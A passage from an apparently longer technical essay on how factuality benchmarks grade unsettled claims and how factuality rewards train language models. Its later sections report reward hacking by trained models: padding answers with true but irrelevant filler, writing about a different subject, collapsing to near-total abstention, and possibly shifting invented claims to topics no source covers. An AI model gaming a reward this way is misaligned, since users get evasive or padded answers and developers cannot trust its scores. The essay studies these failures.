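Three of the 30 labels were annotators' mistakes. In one, the annotator missed that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul* because this appears on the newspaper's Wikipedia page but not on his own. Human grading cost about $4 per answer, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic grader. It searches only the subject's own page, so it can't find evidence on other pages.

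Min and colleagues also checked how often the policy penalized true claims. They searched the whole web for 30 unsupported claims that ChatGPT had made about little-known people and found support for only three, one of them about a memoir by Hibo Wardere that Wikipedia didn't mention. They concluded that Wikipedia's coverage was high enough for biographies.

That conclusion may not hold for better models. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure, and weaker models' unsupported claims are less often true. The sample is also small, and a result of three out of 30 is compatible with an underlying rate from about 2% to 27%.

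### Recall, SAFE and VeriScore

FActScore measures only precision, the share of a model's claims that are supported. Adding a claim raises the expected score only if the claim's chance of being supported is higher than the answer's current score, so a model whose answer scores 80% does best to leave out any claim with a lower chance than that. Min and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend reporting the number of claims and the refusal rate alongside the score.

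SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, extended the method to other topics and added a measure of recall. According to *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark paper that reviews it, SAFE uses GPT-3.5 as the judge and Google Search for evidence. After extraction, the judge rewrites claims with vague references, drops those it considers irrelevant, and runs a series of searches for each remaining claim. SAFE still counts a claim as not supported when the search results neither support nor contradict it.

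Its formula, F1@K, sets a number of supported claims, K, that an answer needs for full recall. If an answer makes N claims and S of them find support, then

precision P = S/N

recall R = S/K, or 1 if S is larger than K

F1@K = 2PR/(P + R), or 0 if S is 0

The choice of K has a large effect on the score. In the results that *HalluLens* quotes, GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 at K = 64 and 66.4 at K = 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8, but scored only 73.5 at K = 64 because it wrote less.

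As long as S is no larger than K, the formula simplifies to 2S/(N + K). Adding a claim raises the expected score if the claim's chance of being supported is above S/(N + K), which is half the current score. For example, with K = 32, an answer with 25 claims, 20 of them supported, has an F1@K of 40/57, or 0.70, so another claim is worth adding if it has more than a 35% chance of being supported. The same claim would need more than an 80% chance under FActScore. SAFE's formula thus sets a much lower threshold for adding uncertain claims, but answers still lose points when the evidence has gaps.

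*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) keeps F1@K but changes which claims enter it. The paper notes that FActScore and SAFE extract nearly everything, including things that nobody could check. When a user asked for a simple explanation of why beetroot is red, the model wrote that the pigment betacyanin "is like a superhero cape", and SAFE's extractor turned this figure of speech into a claim for the fact-checker. No search result will support the claim, so the model loses points.

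VeriScore extracts only claims about an event or state that could in principle be checked against a reliable source. It leaves out opinions, advice, hypotheticals and personal experiences. Human raters preferred its lists of claims to SAFE's in 93% of comparisons. VeriScore then uses each claim as a Google query, and the verifier reads the titles and short text snippets of up to ten results.

Removing claims that nobody could check still leaves checkable claims for which the search finds nothing. For example, one model wrote that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era. This is a factual claim about history, but Song and colleagues found no evidence for or against it even after an extensive search, and VeriScore gives it no credit.

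Song and colleagues distinguish supported, contradicted and inconclusive claims. A claim is inconclusive if the search results leave part of it open or disagree with one another. Their score, however, groups contradicted and inconclusive claims together. They tried automatic verifiers with all three labels, but the models did worse than with two.

The merged category contains very few contradicted claims. Annotators labeled 320 claims by hand using the search results, marking 176 as supported (55%), 9 as contradicted (2.8%) and 135 as inconclusive (42%). So 94% of the claims that VeriScore would count against a model were inconclusive. Some were too vague to check, such as a claim about "a systematic review" in a named journal and year. In other cases the search results covered each part of a claim but not the connection between the parts. Song and colleagues concede that it is hard to decide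 with this system whether an unsupported claim is a hallucination.

### A million articles from memory

*LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) provides a much larger set of claims with all three labels. Three models wrote about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory, without a search tool. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote about a million of them. It began with an article on the American engineer Vannevar Bush and marked terms in it as links. A filter removed duplicates and generic terms such as "engineer", and the model then wrote articles on the remaining terms, repeating the process with the links in each new article.

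The audit uses a judge model, GPT-4.1-nano, to extract up to ten atomic claims from an article. The system then fetches evidence using only the subject's name, so the article's wording can't influence what it finds. The evidence is either the subject's full Wikipedia page or up to three web pages, mostly from a list of 133 rated sites such as Britannica, government agencies and scientific journals. The judge then labels each claim supported, refuted or insufficient (the same as unsettled).

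Under its instructions, only a positive statement that is incompatible with the claim can refute it, and if the evidence doesn't mention something, the verdict must be "insufficient". A program also looks for refutations that the judge explained with phrases like "does not mention" and changes them to "insufficient", which affected 2.3% of the initial refutations. Under these rules, the claim about Julia Faye's role in *Cleopatra* would be "insufficient", whereas Min and colleagues counted it as an error.

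In a random sample of 1,000 GPT-5-mini articles, 567 were on subjects with a Wikipedia page. On those, Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims, refuted 1.2% and left 30.5% unsettled. The grader's policy for the last group decides whether this is a mediocre result or a nearly perfect one:

| Claims | Supported / refuted / unsettled | Penalize | Abstain | Defer to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMpedia, random sample | 68.4% / 1.2% / 30.5% | about 68% | about 98% | about 99% |
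| LLMpedia, one link from the start | 94.0% / 2.0% / 4.0% | about 94% | about 98% | about 98% |
| LLMpedia, six links from the start | 56.0% / 1.0% / 43.0% | about 56% | about 98% | about 99% |
| VeriScore's hand-labeled claims | 55% / 2.8% / 42% | 55% | 95% | 97% |

The LLMpedia scores are approximate because the published percentages are averages over articles. Saeed and Razniewski's own figure for the random sample, excluding unsettled claims, is 97.1% because they calculate the ratio for each article before averaging.

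Subjects tend to get more obscure with each link away from Vannevar Bush. The unsettled share rises at every step, from 4% at one link to 14%, 19%, 26%, 30% and 43% at six. The refuted share stays at 2% or below throughout. A grader that penalizes unsettled claims scores the model much lower on obscure subjects, while a grader that abstains scores it the same. One that defers to the model scores it slightly higher on obscure subjects, because Wikipedia has less information about them that could refute its claims.

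The policy also affects comparisons between models. On subjects each model chose itself, Wikipedia supported 78.6% of GPT-5-mini's claims and 64.5% of those by Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Excluding the unsettled claims raises the figures to 97.8% and 94.1% and shrinks the gap from 14 points to under 4. GPT-5-mini leads either way, but the choice of model appears to matter much less when unsettled claims are excluded.

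Saeed and Razniewski contrast the 68.4% with scores above 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and conclude that benchmarks overstate how reliable models are in long texts. But MMLU has an answer key for every question, so it has no unsettled claims. The 21-point gap exists only if the grader counts unsettled claims as failures rather than leaving them out.

### Do few refutations mean few falsehoods?

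Saeed and Razniewski attribute the trend to limits in the evidence. In their view, the model "is not asserting more falsehoods at depth", and Wikipedia doesn't cover the facts the model states. They may be right, but we can't establish that from the share of claims refuted.

The refuted share is the share of claims that are false multiplied by the chance that the reference material contradicts a false claim, and the evaluator can see only this product. A refuted share of 1.2% means that 2.4% of the claims are false if Wikipedia contradicts half of the false ones, or 12% if it contradicts one in ten. In the extreme case where every unsettled claim is false, Wikipedia contradicts about one false claim in 26. If the judge's verdicts are correct, anywhere from 68% to 99% of the claims in the random sample could be true.

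The chance that Wikipedia contradicts a false claim probably falls as subjects get more obscure. A long article on a famous physicist has dates, places and lists that a false claim can conflict with, but a four-sentence article on a minor official may contain nothing that conflicts with an invented prize or second career. Suppose that one link from the start, 4% of claims are false and Wikipedia contradicts half of them, and that six links out, 20% are false and it contradicts one in twenty of them. The refuted share would then fall from 2% to 1%, as published, even though the model's rate of false claims had risen fivefold. These numbers are invented, but they also fit the published shares of supported and unsettled claims.

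Saeed and Razniewski point out that the share of subjects with a Wikipedia page fell from 100% to 51% over the same distance. The percentages already exclude subjects without a page, so missing pages can't directly explain the trend. But obscure subjects that do have a page probably have a shorter one, which would leave more claims unsettled, true or false.

Some evidence suggests that many of the unsettled claims are true. *LLMPEDIA* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), a second paper that presents the project's public website, shows the audit of an article on the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Wikipedia supported four of the article's ten claims and left six unsettled, and the web sources then supported five of those six. However, the conference is well documented online, and the example was picked for a demonstration.

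The wider web check doesn't settle the matter. Of the 433 subjects in the random sample without a Wikipedia page, the system found usable web evidence for 311. For those, the evidence supported 57.6% of the claims, refuted 0.6% and left 41.8% unsettled. The results leave out the other 122 subjects. An invented subject would most likely be among them, since no reliable site would have a page about it, and the website paper warns that some of the articles may describe things that don't exist. If each of these 122 articles counted as having no supported claims, the combined support rate for all 1,000 articles would be about 57%.

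A human check of the judge also can't show whether the claims are true. One person reviewed 99 of the judge's verdicts on Wikipedia evidence and agreed with 94% of the "insufficient" ones, 88% of the "supported" ones and 82% of the "refuted" ones. This shows that the judge is good at recognizing when the evidence neither supports nor refutes a claim.

At one point in the website paper, Saeed and Razniewski are more careful, writing that an unsettled claim may be obscure knowledge or a plausible hallucination and that the evidence can't show which. To find out, somebody would have to sample unsettled claims at each distance and research them properly, as Min and colleagues did with their 30. If the share that turned out to be true held steady from one link to six, the optimistic reading would be right.

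### The same claims with different evidence

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) directly measured how much a score depends on the source. The study used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and five versions of it that had been trained, with little success, to be more factual. All six wrote biographies, and VeriScore graded them using web search. Amatya and colleagues then kept the same claims and verifier but replaced the search results with passages from the person's Wikipedia article.

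Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that the web supported, while the web supported nearly everything that Wikipedia did. When Wikipedia replaced the web as the source, the original model's average number of supported claims per biography fell from 12.0 to 5.5, and its precision fell from 35% to 14%. Precision fell by about 20 points for every version that wrote full-length answers.

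The ranking also changed. Two of the trained versions, FactGRPO and FLAME, had lower precision than the original model when checked against the web, but higher precision when checked against Wikipedia. The increase with Wikipedia was statistically significant for FactGRPO. A developer would have rejected both methods based on the web results, but might have adopted either based on the Wikipedia results.

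In these figures, the web supported about a third of the claims that Wikipedia didn't support, compared with 10% in the check by Min and colleagues. Several things could explain the difference. Min and colleagues searched by hand and started from claims about little-known people. Amatya and colleagues used a keyword search over 25-word stretches of a single article, which will miss evidence spread over a longer passage, as it often is in Wikipedia. VeriScore also credits true claims that have little to do with the person, which an article about that person would not cover.

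The earlier *FactAlign* (2024), which describes another of the five training methods, reported almost the opposite. It replaced Google with a Wikipedia search tool in SAFE to save money and found that this had "very little impact". The number of supported claims per answer correlated at 0.93 with SAFE's own count, and the number of unsupported claims at 0.82. But a correlation shows only whether the same answers get high and low counts with both search tools. The correlation for supported claims would be perfect even if Wikipedia had supported exactly half as many claims as Google in every answer.

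The questions also differed, because those in *FactAlign* were about objects from 38 topics and not only about people. When Amatya and colleagues repeated that comparison using an index of all of Wikipedia, with 33 million passages, the trained model kept its small lead over the original. Searching all of Wikipedia seems to do less damage than searching one article, but the two tests differ in too many ways to be sure.

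A model's F1@K score can also change when other models are added to or removed from the comparison, because VeriScore sets K to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models compared. The same biographies from the original Llama model scored 0.44 with K = 5 and 0.33 with K = 29.

VeriScore also rejects some true claims even when the retrieved evidence supports them. Two of the researchers labeled 300 claims by hand, using only the retrieved evidence and without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Like VeriScore, they counted a claim as unsupported if the evidence didn't settle it. The two agreed on 78% of the claims, so the task isn't easy for people either. Where they agreed, their labels matched 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections.

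For the other 35% of the rejected claims, VeriScore had overlooked support in the search results. The annotators weren't judging whether claims were true, so these errors are in addition to any caused by gaps in the evidence. If the same error rates held for all the biographies, the original model's precision would be about 57% instead of 35%. This estimate is rough because the sample wasn't representative and the rates cover only claims on which both annotators agreed. Still, it suggests that a rejection by VeriScore is much weaker evidence than an acceptance.

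### Counting only clear contradictions as false

*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for questions about politics and current events, takes the opposite approach to unsettled claims. The company Forum AI worked with journalists, policy experts and intelligence analysts to write NewsBench's grading rules. Like VeriScore, NewsBench first extracts claims specific enough to check. Human raters then search for evidence and may call a claim "false" only if the evidence clearly contradicts it. They label all other claims "true", including ambiguous claims and those on which informed people disagree.

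This rule gives the model the benefit of the doubt by accepting any claim that no source contradicts. Of the 320 claims that the VeriScore annotators labeled, it would count 97% as true, while VeriScore's own rule gives credit to 55%. There is a good case for using it in news, where reliable sources often haven't caught up with events and calling a contested claim false can look like taking sides. But it also accepts invented details that nobody has published anything against, such as a made-up remark by a junior minister at a closed meeting.

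The experts still disagreed despite the rule. On a test set of about 300 claims, their agreement was 0.39 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Wilde and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to how strictly the experts applied the standard. For example, one claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit, and experts could reasonably differ on whether the evidence supported "most".

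The automatic judge that produces the benchmark's scores is stricter than the rule. The published figures imply that it rejected roughly a quarter of the claims in the test set that the experts had accepted. Senior fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 of these rejections and found that 60% were correct or defensible. For example, one answer said that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile program had expired when some remained. In the other 40%, the judge presumably should have accepted the claim under the rule.

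In May 2026 the judge marked as false 0.85% of the claims by GPT-5.5, 3.1% by Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3.6% by Grok 4.3 and 4.3% by Claude Opus 4.7. If the judge rejected a quarter of all true claims, these rates would be higher, so the test set probably contained unusually difficult claims. The rates are also far below typical FActScore or VeriScore error rates, but these models are newer, could search the web, and were not supposed to be penalized for claims that the sources didn't address. A rate of 0.85% therefore doesn't mean that the judge found support for the other 99.15%.

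## Training models on support or on the absence of contradiction

A model trained with a factuality score as its reward tends to learn any kind of answer that scores well, including kinds its developers never intended. Researchers have tried two ways of rewarding long answers with such a score. One gives credit for claims that the sources support, so unsettled claims count against an answer. The other gives full credit to every answer that the sources don't contradict, so unsettled claims don't lower the score. Both produced large gains in the papers that introduced them, but other researchers have mostly found smaller ones.

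The experiments on these two rewards use group-based reinforcement learning, usually a version called GRPO. For each prompt, the model writes several answers, and the grader gives each one a reward. Training then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. A penalty limits how far the model drifts from its original version.

Only reward differences within a group of answers to the same prompt affect training. If every answer in the group earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from the grader's verdicts on that prompt.

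### Rewarding support

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) built a reward from VeriScore, which counts the claims that web search supports and treats claims it cannot settle like contradicted ones. The reward was meant to raise the share of supported claims in answers from reasoning models, which developers train mostly on mathematics and code. On six sets of factual questions, VeriScore found support for 55.0% of the claims by DeepSeek-V3 and 44.7% of those by its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1.

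The original VeriScore program takes about two minutes to grade an answer, which is too slow for training. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues ran its steps in parallel and cut this to under five seconds. If an answer has T claims and S of them find support, its reward is

S/(1 + T) + λ₁ × log(1 + S) + λ₂ × R

Here R is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to a reference model's answer, and 0 otherwise. λ₁ and λ₂ weight the second and third terms. An answer in the wrong format scores −1.

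The first term is roughly the share of claims that are supported. The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero when an answer has no claims. It also gives very short answers low scores. When every claim is supported, an answer with one claim scores 1/2, an answer with ten scores 10/11 and an answer with fifty scores 50/51.

The second term discourages answers with few facts, because the easiest way to raise precision is to leave out everything uncertain. The logarithm makes each additional supported claim add less than the one before.

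The third term guards against true statements that don't answer the question. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes was, the model replied that he was an immigration attorney, added that it had few details about his work, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The first two terms reward this answer highly.

Those two terms also determine which uncertain claims are worth including. Suppose an answer has 30 claims, 20 of them supported. Under the first term alone, adding a claim raises the expected reward if its chance of being supported exceeds the term's current value, 20/31 or about 65%. A λ₁ of 0.1 lowers that threshold to about 56%, and a λ₁ of 0.01 only to about 64%. Gaps in the sources make even true claims less likely to be supported.

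Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 worked examples, then applied the reward on about 4,000 further questions, trying several weights. The win rate in the table is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

| Reward | Share of claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
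| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ₁ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (λ₂ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ₁ = 0.01, λ₂ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ₁ = 0.1, λ₂ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

With the reward for precision and detail, the model's answers had the highest share of supported claims and far more supported claims than the untrained model's, yet GPT-4o preferred them only 36.9% of the time. When Chen, Kulikov and colleagues read the answers, they found that the model had added general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. Adding the relevance term brought the win rate back above 50% unless the weight on detail was high. The version they present as their main result sets λ₁, the weight on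 detail, to zero.

In that version, unsupported claims fell from 22.1 to 10.8 per answer. The counts don't show how many of the missing claims were false and how many were true but undocumented. The final evaluation used a different claim extractor and verifier from those in training, which makes it less likely that the model had merely learned the quirks of one grader. But both graders count unsettled claims as unsupported, and the researchers didn't have people check the answers because of the high cost.

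### Rewarding the absence of contradiction

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward that does not penalize claims the retrieved documents neither support nor contradict. This Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward, or Binary RAR, is 1 if the documents contradict nothing in the answer and 0 otherwise.

They collected the documents before training. For each prompt, they searched the web using an existing answer, stored up to ten pages, and discarded the prompt if they found fewer than three. During training, a search tool picks the eight passages from those pages that best match the model's new answer. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, then reads the whole answer alongside the passages and looks for contradictions. It is instructed to give a score of 1 if the documents don't contradict the answer, even if the answer includes information that isn't in them. Checking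 the whole answer at once is two to four times faster than checking each claim separately.

The two rewards differ most when a claim is unsettled or the model abstains. The table includes only the precision term of the support reward and omits the relevance term, which could add at most 0.1 in the main version.

| Answer | Support reward, S/(1 + T) | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|
| Ten supported claims | 0.91 | 1 |
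| Ten supported claims and one contradicted | 0.83 | 0 |
| Ten supported claims and ten unsettled | 0.48 | 1 |
| One supported claim | 0.50 | 1 |
| "I don't know", with no claims | 0 | 1 |

Binary RAR gives an unsettled claim the same credit as a true one, which is the policy of deferring to the model. In the earlier calculation of incentives, that policy rewarded invention because an unsettled claim earned more than leaving the claim out. Under binary RAR, "I don't know" already earns the maximum, so adding a claim can lower the reward but never raise it. If a subject is so obscure that the documents contradict none of the answers in a group, every answer earns 1 and the reward has no effect on training for that prompt.

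The reward alone therefore favors saying very little, as FACTS Grounding's all-or-nothing rule does. Only the penalty for diverging from the original model keeps the answers informative.

Chen, Asai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model from Alibaba, with each kind of reward. They tested it on biographies and on descriptions of mostly rare subjects, and counted every claim that the evidence didn't support as an error. The average error rate fell from 61.9% to 37.5% with Binary RAR and to 40.6% with a reward based on VeriScore. A third reward, in which a language model rated the general quality of each answer, raised the error rate to 65.4%.

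On biographies, the model trained with Binary RAR wrote 13.6 claims per answer instead of 30.0, while the number of supported claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The number of unsupported claims therefore fell by about three quarters, even though the reward never checks for support.

The model also learned to abstain on short questions. On PopQA, a set of questions about subjects of varying popularity, it abstained on 55.2%. Its wrong answers fell from 71.2% of all questions to 26.8%, while its correct answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. When the researchers told it to guess every time, it was right as often as before training, so it hadn't lost the knowledge.

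The two rewards differed most in their effect on general helpfulness. On AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers to everyday requests, Qwen3-8B scored 54.7 before training, 53.9 after training with Binary RAR and 42.2 after training with the support reward. The model trained for support tended to write high-level statements that were trivially true.

This comparison is less favorable to Binary RAR than it looks, because the support reward it used apparently had no relevance term. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues saw the same loss of helpfulness when they left that term out, but not when they included it. The drop to 42.2 is probably due more to using a reward that measures only precision than to rewarding support in general.

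### How models gamed the variants

Chen, Asai and colleagues also tested variants of their reward. One was the share of claims that no document contradicted. The model trained with this reward learned to add correct but less relevant statements, and its AlpacaEval score fell.

Under the per-claim reward, an answer in which the documents contradict two of ten claims scores 0.8, and adding ten safe but pointless claims raises that to 18/20, or 0.9. Under Binary RAR, the same answer scores 0 however much the model adds, because one contradiction fails the whole answer. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues saw a similar failure when rewarding support, so filler seems to come from rewarding the share of claims that pass, whether or not the grader passes claims the documents don't settle.

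Answers still became less helpful when VeriScore was converted to a pass-or-fail grade with a pass mark of 50%. When the grader rated factuality from 0 to 10 instead of 0 or 1, the model learned to write in the style that the grader scored higher.

Binary RAR fails if the penalty for drifting from the original model is too weak. At a penalty weight of 0.001, one model wrote short, uninformative answers that contradicted nothing, and tripling the weight prevented this. The main run with Qwen3-8B also used 0.001 but kept its AlpacaEval score, so the safe value seems to depend on the model. The researchers also stopped any training run that lost more than 10% on a test of general ability. Developers who use this reward need a separate check for uninformative answers, because the reward can't detect them.

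### Training on contradiction, testing for support

Chen, Asai and colleagues trained the model to avoid contradictions but tested how many of its claims had support. The result is more convincing in one respect, because the model did well on a stricter test than the one it trained on. But the result leaves open a question about false claims that no document contradicts.

In theory, Binary RAR discourages false claims only where someone has written down the truth. Suppose two claims each have a 50% chance of being true. The first is about the date of a well-known battle. The documents would contradict half of all false claims of this kind, so a model that includes it would lose the reward 25% of the time. The second is about what a minor official said to his brother. The documents would contradict only one in fifty false claims of this kind, so a model that includes it would lose the reward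 1% of the time. Training would discourage the first claim much more, although the second is just as likely to be false.

A model could exploit this by moving its made-up claims to subjects that nobody has documented. The biography results suggest that Qwen3-8B didn't do this on a large scale. Unsupported claims fell from about 21 per answer to 5. Even if the documents contradicted half of the original 21, the model must have dropped at least five or six unsettled claims, which the reward did not penalize. This is probably because the model can't predict which of its doubtful claims the documents will contradict, so it learns to drop doubtful claims in general.

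The five that remain might be true facts missing from the evidence, or they might be mostly inventions that nothing in the evidence contradicted. Either would produce the published error rate. A longer training run could also teach the model which kinds of claims are penalized and which never are.

The way the researchers collected their documents adds to the uncertainty. They searched with an existing answer to each prompt, so the stored pages mostly cover the topics in that answer. If the model's own answer goes in another direction, the pages may neither support nor contradict its claims, whether those claims are true or false. To settle the question, somebody would have to label claims from before and after training as supported, contradicted or unsettled, and then research a sample of the unsettled ones by hand. If a larger share of those were false after training than before, the reward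 would have taught the model to make false claims that the pages don't contradict.

### Attempts to repeat the gains

Two later studies retrained models with these rewards and found less improvement. *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested both rewards on four models and graded the answers with VeriScore's F1, which combines precision with the number of supported claims. Neither reward changed the average score of Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B by as much as one point. Qwen3-14B gained 1.7 points with the support reward and 1.0 with Binary RAR. Only Llama 3.1 8B improved clearly, from 61.5 to about 68 with either reward.

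The choice of metric can't easily explain the difference from the original results. If full recall requires 20 supported claims per answer, F1 calculated from the biography counts that Chen, Asai and colleagues published for Qwen3-8B rises from about 35 before training to 51 after, whereas Luo and colleagues measured 39.9 before and 40.1 after. But Luo and colleagues used the two rewards as baselines for their own method, and researchers often put less effort into tuning baselines.

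Their own method also trains the model on support. VeriScore grades each step of the model's reasoning, and the model learns to label steps as reliable or unreliable and to write its final answer from the reliable ones. This raised the average for Qwen3-8B from 65.6 to 69.1, and to 70.6 after further training with a stronger model as the teacher. A model trained this way can still include a doubtful fact in its reasoning and leave it out of the answer.

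Amatya and colleagues retrained models with five methods, which did not include Binary RAR. One of the five, which they call FactGRPO, uses the reward from Chen, Kulikov and colleagues. With FactGRPO, the share of supported claims in biographies rose from 35.8% to 36.9%, whereas the original paper reported a rise from 25.9% to 47.1%. The number of supported claims per biography fell from 12.1 to 10.9 instead of rising.

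This result is weak evidence against the reward itself. The new run had 400 training steps, 11% of the published number, and adjusted a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Amatya and colleagues predicted before the evaluation that the gain would be far below the published one, and describe the result as a limit on what a tenth of the training can do.

The other methods also performed poorly. When Amatya and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with each of the five methods and graded the results in the same way, almost none of the differences in favor of the trained models were statistically significant. One exception was a small gain for FactGRPO on biographies after irrelevant claims were removed, and even that depended on how many claims the formula required for full recall.

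The models trained by the original developers sometimes did better. The released version of FactAlign, another of the five, had 12.0 unsupported claims per answer, compared with 14.7 for the model it started from, and slightly more supported claims. A retrained version got worse, probably because it lacked part of the original training data. So training for support can work, but the gains seem to depend on details that are hard to reproduce.

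When a model can't answer a question, the support reward can also favor writing about another subject over a plain "I don't know," which would earn 0. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one of the retrained models wrote that it had no information about him, then described what garden designers do and named three famous ones. The precision term gave this answer 0.93. Asked about a humorist called Shaolin, the same model described the Shaolin Temple in China and earned 0.84.

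These examples come from a first run without the relevance term. A second run included the term, worth only 0.1, but Amatya and colleagues found no measurable benefit. True but irrelevant claims appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies. The rate was about the same or higher, up to 46%, for the other trained models that wrote at length. The reward does not penalize filler, but this comparison provides no evidence that the short training run made filler more common.

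FAITH, a method designed to make models answer according to what they know, failed in the opposite way. Its biographies shrank from 274 words to an average of three. They had the highest precision, 37.4%, but only 0.4 supported claims each. The shrinking probably came mainly from an earlier training stage rather than from the reward, since answers had already fallen to three words when the model learned from examples with very short answers. The reward then gave the model no reason to write more, because it accepted any answer that formed part of the correct one.

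### When declining earns the most

Binary RAR gives "I don't know" full credit, while the support reward gives it almost none. For short questions with an answer key, developers can directly set how much credit a model gets for abstaining. As with confidence targets, that credit determines how sure the model has to be before answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

KnowRL, also among the five methods that Amatya and colleagues retrained, gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining. If a model has probability p of being right, answering earns an average of 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 points, which is more than declining earns only if p is greater than 2/3. A small model is rarely that likely to be right on difficult questions, and several training runs ended with the model declining at least 97% of questions. Adding a preparatory stage on worked examples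 and lowering the learning rate together prevented this.

A published improvement can hide the same behavior. In the rerun, training raised the released KnowRL model's accuracy on SimpleQA from 2.0% to 5.7%, much as its developers had reported. But that accuracy excludes questions the model declined, and after training it declined 93% of questions, up from 10%. It answered two of the 500 questions correctly, down from nine before training.

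*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. Answering has a higher expected reward than declining if the model is more likely to be right than wrong. Within a group of answers to the same question, declining scores above the average exactly when wrong answers outnumber correct ones, so the reward encourages declining on hard questions and discourages it on easy ones.

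Researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions that come with web pages. Another language model checked its answers against the answer key. Wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, correct ones rose from 48.8% to 56.6%, and the model declined to answer the remaining 24% of questions. When the reward counted declining as an error, the model got 60.3% right and 39.5% wrong, and almost never declined.

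Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for declining:

| Reward for declining | Answering pays above | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% confidence | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They conclude that 0 gives the best balance. That is true under their main score, which subtracts wrong answers from correct ones and gives no credit for declining. If declining were worth half as much to the user as a correct answer, the model trained with 0.5 would score higher. In a field where errors do serious harm, it may be reasonable to lose six points of accuracy to avoid some of those errors.

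In the experiment most relevant to unsettled claims, Wei and colleagues changed only the grader, using a simple rule-based checker instead of a language model to compare answers with the key. The trained model then answered only 3.6% of questions wrongly, but it declined to answer about 96% of the time, and the published scores imply that it answered almost none correctly.

Rules that compare wording miss many correct answers. For example, one question in the set asks how many times the singer Lizzo has won the Grammy Award for Album of the Year. The reference answer is that she has never won it, though she has been nominated twice. The model answered "0", which a grading language model marked correct but a check for matching text would have marked wrong.

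As with confidence targets, a correct answer earns its point only if the checker recognizes it. If the checker's rule missed more than half of the correct answers, this reward would make declining to answer the best choice even for a model that is certain, which would be enough to explain the collapse. The answer key contained the answers, but the checker's failure to match them had the same effect as a large gap in the reference material.

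### Training on claims the model itself rates as true

Developers can also use signals inside the model to decide which claims to train on. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, Newman, Ravichander and colleagues (2025) compared this with checking claims against documents. They had three small models write descriptions of people, stories and medical terms, removed the claims that failed a filter, and trained each model to imitate what was left, without using a reward.

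The document filter kept a claim only if the matching Wikipedia text supported it. The internal filter used a *probe*, a simple statistical classifier that uses the model's internal activity while the model processes a claim to predict whether the claim has support. Newman and colleagues treat the probe's prediction as a measure of what the model believes. To keep the comparison fair, they gave every version the same number of claims per training example.

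The internal filter generally worked better, even though documents supported fewer of the claims it kept. For biographies by Mistral 7B, the share of supported claims was 29.6% before training, 69.5% after training with the document filter and 76.6% with the internal one. It was 54.9% after training on the Wikipedia text itself. Newman and colleagues suspect that training a model on unfamiliar facts teaches it to make claims about unfamiliar subjects, and that this does more harm than some errors in familiar material. For story plots by Llama 2 7B, however, the two filters were practically equal, at 59.2% and 59.1%.

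About half of the gain for Mistral's biographies came from the model learning to write less and decline more often, rather than from choosing the right claims. A filter that kept claims at random still raised the share to 53.4%. With the internal filter, biographies shrank from 63 claims to between ten and eleven, and the model declined 29% of requests.

The filters treat unsettled claims differently. If Wikipedia doesn't mention that an actor gave money to charity, the document filter removes the claim, while the internal filter can keep it. The internal filter can also remove a documented fact that the model doesn't seem to know. The internal filter thus defers to the model, but it relies on what the probe detects in the model instead of on what the model wrote.

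But the probe isn't independent of documents. Newman and colleagues trained it on claims about separate subjects, which they had labeled by checking Wikipedia. A probe trained this way could learn to recognize claims likely to appear in an encyclopedia, as well as claims the model represents as true. The claims that only the internal filter accepted were usually shorter and less detailed, which makes them easier to support. Newman and colleagues also graded the trained models against documents, so their results can't show whether the unsettled claims the probe accepted were true.

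The method also needs a model that already has some knowledge of the subject. A model with no knowledge of a field would learn only to decline to answer. Newman and colleagues warn that if a model has less knowledge of people of some genders or races, this training could teach it to decline more often when a user asks about them.

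## Rewards that pay for claims no checker can confirm

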